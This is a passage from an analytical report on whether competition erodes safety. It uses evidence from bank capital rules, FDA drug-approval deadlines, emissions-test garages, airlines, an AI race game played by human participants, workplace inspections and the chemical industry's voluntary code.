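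The United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard in January 1987. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so other governments had a strong reason to negotiate. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, which included Japan, agreed that internationally active banks should have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. This agreement, the first Basel accord, was meant to make banks safer and to stop them from competing by holding less capital.

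The accord probably did not remove the Japanese advantage. Japan's negotiators secured a provision that let banks count as capital 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned, while Japanese share prices were soaring. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) examined how bank shares moved as news of the agreement came out. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32%, while those in other countries' banks made no significant gains. If investors had expected the accord to take business away from Japanese banks, the opposite result would have been likely. Japanese share prices collapsed from 1990, wiping out much of the capital that banks had counted from unrealised gains.

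### The latest rules, delayed and diluted

The Basel Committee has revised the accord several times. Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis, raised capital requirements sharply. According to Kress, the largest American banks' ratios of common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, rose from the low single digits to about 13%. The final part of Basel III, which the committee agreed on in 2017, was mainly meant to limit how far banks could lower their own requirements by using internal models that made their assets look safe.

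Nearly a decade later, major economies are still putting it into effect. The EU applied most of the rules in January 2025, but softened some, including those for loans to companies without a credit rating, for several years. It postponed the rules on trading risk by a year, then postponed them again in June 2025, to January 2027. The European Commission said it wanted EU banks to compete on equal terms with banks elsewhere.

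Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gave a similar reason in January 2025, when it delayed its version until January 2027. It cited uncertainty about American plans, as well as competitiveness and growth. Later that year it proposed delaying until 2028 the part that covers banks' own models of trading risk. In December 2025 the Bank of England also lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets.

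Each regulator was waiting partly for the others. AI developers describe the same collective action problem among firms.

The United States went from proposing higher capital requirements to proposing lower ones. In 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed rules that would have raised requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, according to Banking Dive. The increase across all affected banking groups would have been 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Barr later proposed a 9% increase for the biggest banks instead, Banking Dive reports. Neither proposal took effect. In March 2026, under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, regulators proposed reducing requirements. Together with changes to the Fed's stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession, the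 new rules would cut common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to a staff memo described in OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains that the Basel part of the package would by itself raise capital by 1.4% on average for some banks. Most of the reduction for the largest banks comes from the stress tests and from a lower surcharge on the eight banks whose failure would do the most damage. The surcharge deliberately charges those eight banks for the risk they impose on everyone else.

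Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, argued that excessive requirements make banks less competitive, restrict credit and push ordinary lending into less regulated firms. The studies of Britain and of American mortgages support the last claim. Bowman also noted that the proposal is stricter than the international standard in one important way, because it doesn't let banks use their own models for credit risk. Five banking associations, including the American Bankers Association, welcomed the package, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), though large banks asked for further changes in June.

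Barr, still a member of the Fed's board, cast the only vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 significant ways in which it is weaker than Basel III and warned that it could set off a "race to the bottom". The Basel standard sets a minimum for the capital requirement that a bank can calculate with its own models of trading risk. The American proposal removes that minimum and caps the requirement at the result of the standard formula, so a bank whose model shows a higher risk could use the lower number. Barr estimated that the proposal and an earlier change to another capital rule would together reduce capital requirements for the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion.

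The argument about foreign competition is the weakest part of the case for the cuts. Kress notes that American banks have earned higher returns than European ones for over a decade despite higher requirements. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules were crippling American banks, though it doesn't show that capital requirements cost banks nothing, because a stronger American economy may explain much of the difference. Looser rules can also change competition at home. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr objected that the earlier change favoured the biggest banks over community and regional ones. The March proposals, however, would give most smaller banks a larger percentage cut.

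In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to finalise changes to its stress tests, including averaging the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed expected to finish the capital rules shortly. The board has scheduled its vote on them for December 10 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

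Kress estimates that the March proposals would lower the system's common equity ratio from 13.4% to about 12.9%. In the pessimistic calculation above, a half-point reduction in capital would lower the rate on a business loan by about 6 basis points, saving $600 a year on $1 million. If Modigliani and Miller are right, the saving would be less than $70. Savings that small are unlikely to bring much lending back to banks, especially from online mortgage lenders that grew while charging 14–16 basis points more than their rivals. The proposals might have more effect in businesses such as mortgage servicing, where they change the treatment of specific assets.

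## Does competitive pressure lead to less safe products?

Companies object to safety rules because the rules take time, cost money or drive away customers. The opposite worry is that a company that is rushed or afraid of losing customers will make a more dangerous product. Boeing's 737 MAX fits that description, but one aircraft can't show how often this happens. Formal race models don't show it either, because they assume that haste makes a product less safe.

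Studies of drugs, garages and airlines, and recently of people playing a game, have tested parts of the idea that competition makes products less safe. The drug studies measure the effect of rushing, whatever the cause. The garage study comes closest to measuring the effect of competition itself.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients' groups wanted treatments sooner, so Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for other drugs, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed its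 targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), found that review deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in its eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline moved from twelve months to ten.

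The drugs approved at the last minute also had more safety problems later. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with the other drugs. They also had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If companies withdrew 3% of the other drugs for safety reasons, for example, they would have withdrawn about 18% of the last-minute ones.

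Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are rough. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, and 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings. An earlier study by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published in 2008, also gave a rough estimate for withdrawals, an odds ratio of 5.5 with an interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

The difficulty of the drugs alone would not explain why safety problems peak among those approved just before the deadline. Drugs with worrying data may take longer to review and cause problems however long the FDA takes, but then safety problems would rise steadily with review time. The comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which presumably include many of the hardest cases. Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they matched last-minute drugs with similar drugs approved at other times.

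They suspect that the problems arise in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the dose, the warnings and the list of patients who shouldn't take the drug. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end of reviews. The FDA also consulted its outside advisers less often once it had deadlines. If this explanation is right, many of the rushed drugs deserved approval but needed better instructions.

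FDA staff dispute the whole pattern. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used the agency's internal records on 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards for their study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that the timing of approval within the review period predicted neither withdrawals nor new boxed warnings. The sample contained only 11 withdrawals, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also left out the first five years of the deadlines, when the FDA was still adjusting to them. I think the deadlines probably did some harm, but neither side's data include enough withdrawals to estimate how much.

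Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to receive a new boxed warning. This is weak evidence that faster review makes drugs less safe, because priority drugs tend to treat serious illnesses that have few other treatments, and doctors and regulators accept more risk from such drugs.

### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected data on drug approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year. None of these regulators had an official target for the calendar year, and the FDA's financial year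 ends in September. The researchers concluded that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later received about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The result is statistically stronger in Europe than in the United States. In years when regulators left more of their approvals until December, the December drugs had even more reports.

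Cohen and colleagues checked several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the American results held after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug. Companies also didn't seem to be timing risky applications to reach a tired regulator in December. Drugs due for a December decision based on their submission dates had no more reports than usual.

The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure is based on 77 December approvals a year, each with 20% more reports than the average of 1,200 for drugs approved at other times. That adds up to about 18,500 extra reports, and the researchers get 1,400 deaths by applying the 7.6% share of American reports that involve a death. These reports are a weak basis for counting deaths, because doctors and patients can report a death that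 the drug didn't cause, and many drug-related deaths never reach the database.

Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the rush does more harm than good overall. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushing in December might bring their standards closer to the ideal. But it would be odd to relax standards only for drugs that happen to come up for review before a holiday. The researchers suggest that regulators could hold approvals from busy periods and review them again in January.

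### Did faster review save more lives than it cost?

Slow review also harms patients, because some die waiting for a drug that works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the two harms. They estimated that faster review under the 1992 law and its 1997 renewal was worth $14–31 billion. Drug companies gained $7–11 billion of this from selling drugs sooner, and patients gained $7–20 billion from getting them sooner.

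Philipson and colleagues converted the total into 140,000–310,000 years of life saved by dividing the dollar gains by $100,000 per year of life. The figures therefore include the companies' profits and don't measure how much longer patients lived. The researchers compared this gain with a loss of at most 56,000 years of life from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called that loss an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to faster review and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

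The bound looks far too low because of how it counts deaths from one drug, Vioxx. Merck introduced Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after evidence that it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used the FDA's database of reported side effects to estimate that Vioxx caused 1,349 deaths. But the database contains only the cases that someone chose to report, and the FDA warns against using it to work out how common a side effect is.

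FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of Californians who took Vioxx with those of people who took similar painkillers. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 heart attacks across the United States. If 44% were fatal, Vioxx killed roughly 39,000–62,000 people. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a model built on assumptions. Still, Graham's method is much better suited to estimating how many people Vioxx harmed than counting voluntary reports.

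Philipson and colleagues assumed that each patient who died of a heart attack lost 16.2 years of life. At that rate, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 630,000–1,000,000 years of life. That is at least eleven times their upper bound for the years lost to all the withdrawn drugs, and at least twice their highest estimate of the years gained.

That doesn't prove that faster review was a mistake, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review too. In that case, the delay would have protected only the people who would otherwise have taken Vioxx during the extra months. On these figures, the deaths from Vioxx cancel out all the gains from faster review if a slower one would have had a high enough chance of keeping the drug off the market. Nobody knows the real chance, and the threshold for that ranges from 14% to 49% depending on which estimates of the gains and deaths one uses.

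Faster review yields small gains from each of many drugs, while most of the harm may come from one bad decision about a popular drug. An estimate based on a few years of data can therefore change from a large benefit to a large loss depending on whether those years include a case like Vioxx and how researchers count the people harmed.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

The FDA has no competitors, so the drug studies can't show whether competition itself makes firms less careful. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined this question in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using data on car emissions tests in New York State. The state requires drivers to have their cars tested but leaves the testing to private garages. The data covered 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages.

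A driver whose car fails the test has to pay for repairs and may take future business elsewhere. That business can be worth thousands of dollars a year, so the garage has a good reason to pass a car that should fail. Where the state sets the price of the test, garages can't attract drivers with discounts, but they can by being lenient. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed.

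Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. New garages were the most lenient, probably because they had few regular customers and a high risk of going out of business. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition.

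Competition between garages increased pass rates more for cars whose test results were easier to fake. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic measures the exhaust and can cheat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. Newer cars have a computer that records faults, which makes cheating harder. The larger increase for older cars is the strongest evidence against another explanation for the higher pass rates, which is that garages cluster in cities, where drivers may own newer or cleaner cars. If city cars were simply cleaner, there would be no obvious reason for the effect of competition to depend on how easy it was to cheat.

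This is good evidence that competition can make firms less careful, but it comes from a market where customers want the unsafe result, because drivers save on repairs while other people breathe the exhaust. Someone buying a plane ticket or a heart valve wants it to be safe, even if they can't judge how safe it is. Bennett and colleagues' results are therefore most relevant to AI when a user wants help that could hurt other people and a rival company's model will provide it.

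### Airlines short of money

Passengers and crew both suffer when an airline neglects safety, which should make airlines more careful than garages. An airline short of money may still put off maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. Its owners also have less to lose from a crash if the company is already close to bankruptcy.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines tended to have higher accident rates after a year of low profits, particularly if they were small or medium-sized. Rose used the previous year's profits because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens. Rose also adjusted for the number and length of flights, each airline's experience, and changes over time.

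Even then, the average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, and a fatal one about every six years, so it is hard to estimate the effect precisely. More importantly, profits don't measure competition. An airline can lose money because fuel is expensive or it is badly managed, and a profitable one can face fierce rivals. Rose warned against treating the results as evidence for or against airline deregulation, which had exposed airlines to more competition.

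A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that its results differed from its profit goal, in either direction.

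That result is hard to explain if airlines are simply more dangerous when they are short of money. Perhaps an airline that has narrowly missed its goal is tempted by small savings because they would be enough to reach it, whereas they wouldn't help an airline that has missed by a lot. The FDA's deadlines may work similarly, since reviewers have a reason to rush a review that is nearly due but not one that is already late. But this is only a guess about airlines, and the two studies cover entirely different periods.

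### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them forward by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

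The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose safely, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses unsafely just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets fewer than 9. If both always choose unsafely, they tie again, but each has a 90% chance of losing everything and can expect about 7 points. Each player therefore has a strong reason to choose unsafely once, even though both do badly if they always choose unsafely.

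Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally liked risk would make more unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the result in their title comes from that search.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. If a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80–90%. The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival,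 the estimated effect of position was in the opposite direction. I would put much more weight on the copying result than on the paper's title.

An experiment like this can isolate how people respond to a rival, which is very hard to do in a real industry, but it can't show how a company would behave. Players had no customers, regulators or reputation to think about, and no colleagues to object. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm people who had no part in the race. Real companies might therefore be more reckless than the players, although the threat of lawsuits or regulation might make them more careful.

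Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in all three groups and changed only the risk. Their experiment shows how people behave during a race, but no group developed the same technology without a rival. We therefore can't tell how many of the unsafe choices were caused by competition, because players might have made some of them anyway for the faster progress and higher pay.

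## Do safer firms lose customers or market share?

In the earlier price example, a firm lost 10% of its sales when it alone spent 2.5% of its price on safety. Comparing careful and careless firms in the same market may not reveal such losses in practice, because careful firms may also be better managed and could do well despite what they spend on safety.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary scheme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. In congressional testimony titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), the economist David Levine pointed out that a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join. Members would therefore tend to have below-average injury rates even if the scheme had no effect.

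### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. A random inspection can impose safety costs on one firm but not its rivals, and well-run and badly run firms are equally likely to be chosen. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study behind the testimony, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

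Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8% to 40%). The published limits differ slightly, apparently because they are on a logarithmic scale. The effects on business were small, but some of the estimates are imprecise.

| Outcome | Effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
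| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others. That is a difference of about five firms, which could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on jobs is good, since the interval rules out a fall in employment of more than about half a percent. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the data are also consistent with a loss of 8%. At the elasticity of 4 used in the price example, a firm would lose that much if safety raised its prices by about 2%. EU chemical companies spend roughly 2% of their sales on regulation, so this result doesn't rule out a serious cost that a firm bears and its competitors don't.

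Lower injury costs offset some of whatever the firms spent on fixing hazards. The average firm's workers' compensation costs were about $25,000 a year, so a 26% cut saved the firm and its insurer about $33,000 over five years. Levine estimates a total saving of $98,000–197,000 by adding $2–5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of direct costs. That ratio comes from a survey of business executives, so the $33,000 estimate is more reliable. Neither estimate subtracts what firms spent on fixing hazards.

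The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely. The study also provides little evidence about the cost of rules that firms follow without an inspection.

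### A larger federal trial

The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a lottery to choose which especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the work, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Selection had no significant effect on sales, employment, survival or any other business outcome.

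Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger benefit from the same programme, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The estimates probably differ partly because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, and the 3% figure is not adjusted for this.

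The federal results agree with those from California, but they don't settle whether inspections cause a modest loss of sales. Johnson and colleagues had planned to report the business outcomes but left them out of the published paper, and Arnold Ventures gives no confidence intervals for them. The federal study had 16 times as many workplaces as the California study, so its intervals would probably be much narrower.

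An average effect near zero could also reflect gains at some firms and losses at others. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. In a typical year, about 1% of plants closed. Fines below $100 per worker were associated with a closure rate 0.5 percentage points lower, and larger fines with a rate 0.7 points higher. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between them is borderline significant. Employment initially rose at plants with small fines and fell at those with large ones, but both effects faded within a few years.

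Watson suggests that small fines tend to involve hazards that are cheap to fix. To protect workers from lead, a firm often only has to wash their clothes, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Methylene chloride, an industrial chemical, requires regular monitoring and air filtration equipment that costs $4,000–9,000 per unit, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Managers may overlook cheap fixes that would save them money, in which case an inspector who insists on those fixes helps the firm. However, plants with large fines may also have been doing worse before the inspection, in ways that Watson's matching missed.

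### Are safer firms simply better run?

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) found that dangerous organisations lasted longer than safe ones among more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with claims for disabling injuries survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. This is the opposite of what we would expect if good management made firms both safer and more successful. Most of the researchers had expected safe workplaces to do better because they would attract and keep good staff.

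Large, established firms benefited most from being unsafe, while firms with fewer than 30 employees benefited little or not at all. This weakens the case for relying on the market to reward safety, because large firms are the ones best able to afford it.

The 56% figure probably overstates what a firm gains by neglecting safety, because a busy firm has more chances to injure someone and is also less likely to close. Pagell and colleagues adjusted for growth, output per worker and industry, but these are only rough measures of how busy a firm is. The California study avoids this problem because inspectors chose firms at random, regardless of how busy each firm was. It also measures the effect of a fairly small improvement in safety. Both findings could therefore be right if the first improvements cost much less than making a workplace very safe.

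The evidence from airlines is mixed. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes studies that used service complaints as a sign of how well an airline was run. Among 21 regional American airlines, those with more complaints also had more safety incidents, but there was no such link among nine major airlines. Good management may explain why some safe firms succeed, but this explanation doesn't seem to apply generally.

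### Banks in and out of a crisis

A factory's customers rarely know how many of its workers get hurt, so they can't switch to a safer one. Safety should increase a firm's sales more when customers can see failures and tell who is responsible.

Berger and Bouwman (2013), in *How does capital affect bank performance during financial crises?*, studied American banks over about 25 years. Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive and gained market share at all times, while medium-sized and large banks benefited mainly during banking crises. Their 2011 version of the paper found a similar pattern for profits.

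In normal times, deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout give depositors and other creditors little reason to check a bank's capital. Customers have more reason to look for a bank that will last when others are failing. Capital could also help a bank even if its customers don't notice it, because banks that are short of capital have to cut their lending in a crisis, and better-capitalized rivals can then take their borrowers.

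These results are compatible with the British study, in which banks lost business to foreign branches after regulators raised their capital requirements. That study measured the effects of forced increases, whereas banks in the American study largely chose how much capital to hold above the minimum. Well-run banks might keep more capital and also attract more customers, which would make capital look more useful than it is. Capital could also look less useful than it is. *Capital and earnings in banking* notes that a profitable bank may choose to hold less capital because it expects its earnings to cover any losses.

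A cautious large bank may have to pay for extra capital through many quiet years to win business in a few bad ones. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profits has little reason to do that.

### What passengers notice

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that even plane crashes, which are very visible, had little or no effect on demand for the airline involved before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. They found only weak signs of an effect afterwards. They studied demand because insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident but not the loss of customers.

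In Borenstein and Zimmerman's study, airlines that had a crash lost 10–15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's, according to Savage. Moses and Savage report in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that shareholders lost $4.5 million on average. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that this was tiny compared with the total cost of an accident to society. An airline may cut its fares after a crash to keep passengers, so these studies could understate how many would otherwise have left.

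Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Between 1981 and 1999, an airline that had an accident lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, or nearly 5% of its annual traffic. Its rivals also temporarily lost about 5% of their traffic. Some passengers evidently became more afraid of flying, which reduced any gain to those rivals.

Savage argues that airlines should, in theory, want to offer different levels of safety. If one airline were noticeably safer and more expensive than another, the two would compete less fiercely on price and both could earn more. In practice, the big airlines have similar safety records and almost never mention safety in their advertising. Crashes are too rare to show which of two ordinary airlines is safer, and many have such unusual causes that passengers can't tell whether the airline was at fault. Even safety professionals find it hard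 to judge an airline from its training and maintenance. An airline that raised its standards would therefore struggle to persuade passengers to pay for them.

For the same reason, an airline can cut its safety spending without losing customers at first. It saves money immediately and can charge the same fares as more careful airlines until any extra crashes happen, which may take years. Customers sometimes avoid airlines with notoriously bad safety records, and some of these airlines have had to shrink or close. This gives airlines a reason to avoid becoming notorious, but much less reason to be safer than average. Boeing lost market share after the 737 MAX crashes, but regulators had grounded the aircraft, so the loss is not clear evidence that customers punish less safe firms.

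### Vioxx and its main rival

Merck sold about $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, the year before it withdrew the painkiller. Pfizer's sales of Celebrex, a drug of the same class, fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005, even though Pfizer might have expected to win much of the Vioxx business.

Doctors also had reason to distrust Celebrex itself. In December 2004 a trial linked high doses of it to heart problems, and in 2005 the FDA required a boxed warning. Merck's losses are a poor measure of how customers respond to danger, because Merck took Vioxx off the market before they could decide for themselves. But Merck's failure probably made doctors more suspicious of similar drugs, just as a crash in Taiwan put passengers off flying with other airlines. When customers blame a whole industry for one firm's mistake, careful firms have a commercial reason to want their rivals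 to be careful.

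## When do shared standards hold against competition?

A careful firm has a reason to hold its rivals to its own standards if it suffers for their mistakes or if its safety measures cost money. In the earlier price example, a safety measure cut a firm's profit by 10% when only that firm paid for it, but by 2.5% when every firm did. Firms that agree on a shared standard are trying to make sure they all pay.

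But each firm then gains by cheating. Suppose every firm in the example has agreed to spend 3 per unit on safety and now charges 123. A firm that secretly skips the measure still sells its 975 units but earns 33 on each instead of 30, which adds 2,925 to its profit. Cheating pays unless the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds that gain. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 5,850 to deter the firm. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 29,250, which is everything an honest firm earns.

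A standard therefore needs inspections and a penalty large enough to deter cheating, given how often inspectors catch it. It also has to cover every serious rival, because a firm outside the agreement can openly skip the safety measure.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Barnett and King used share prices to measure this damage in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). Before Bhopal, a typical accident at one American chemical company reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% within five days. After Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%.

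The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies. Companies had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but they chose their own targets. They also graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company, but it had never done so, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other.

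In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size making the same kind of product. By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members.

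The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies. But the adjusted test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. The safest conclusion is that the code didn't make members improve faster. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while falling behind its competitors.

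Economists would have predicted two problems with such a code. The first is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Barnett and King found that once Responsible Care began, an accident at one company barely affected other companies' share prices. Companies outside the code were protected as much as members, so they had little reason to join. Members could also do very little and still benefit from the others' efforts.

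The other problem is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. A company with a bad record gains more from the reputation that membership brings than a clean one does, and if nobody checks, it can join without changing much. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members, although large and well-known companies were too. They found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

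Adverse selection also makes the code hard to evaluate, because members might have polluted more anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. Suppose regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has to spend less extra to comply with the code, so it is more likely to be a member, but the order doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more when their owners join for this kind of reason, membership itself is probably the cause.

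In an early draft of the study, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxic air pollution per worker than comparable plants in some versions of the analysis, and they emitted no less in the others. The version published in 2013 put the increase at about 16%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts. The method assumes that a company doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to its others. If companies do, the results probably make membership look better than it was.

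*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found a much better result for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. Members may have done better on accidents than on emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and halts its production, while the harm from everyday emissions falls mostly on other people. Companies may follow a voluntary code when it helps them avoid their own losses and neglect the parts that mainly protect their neighbours.

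### The industry brings in auditors

The association had begun to put more pressure on its members before most of this research came out. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that in 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for members to put the whole code into practice, and began naming lagging companies to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show everyone the results. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. That may have raised the members' average performance, but a company that resigns from a voluntary scheme can go on competing with those that stay.

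Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, responded to critics in 2002 by saying that the programme had changed significantly that year. He said a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and outside checks on security had become compulsory (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to have outside auditors certify its management system.

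There is no sign that certification reduced pollution or accidents, although it should have fixed the code's most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These studies can't rule out a small improvement, or one that came after 2010.

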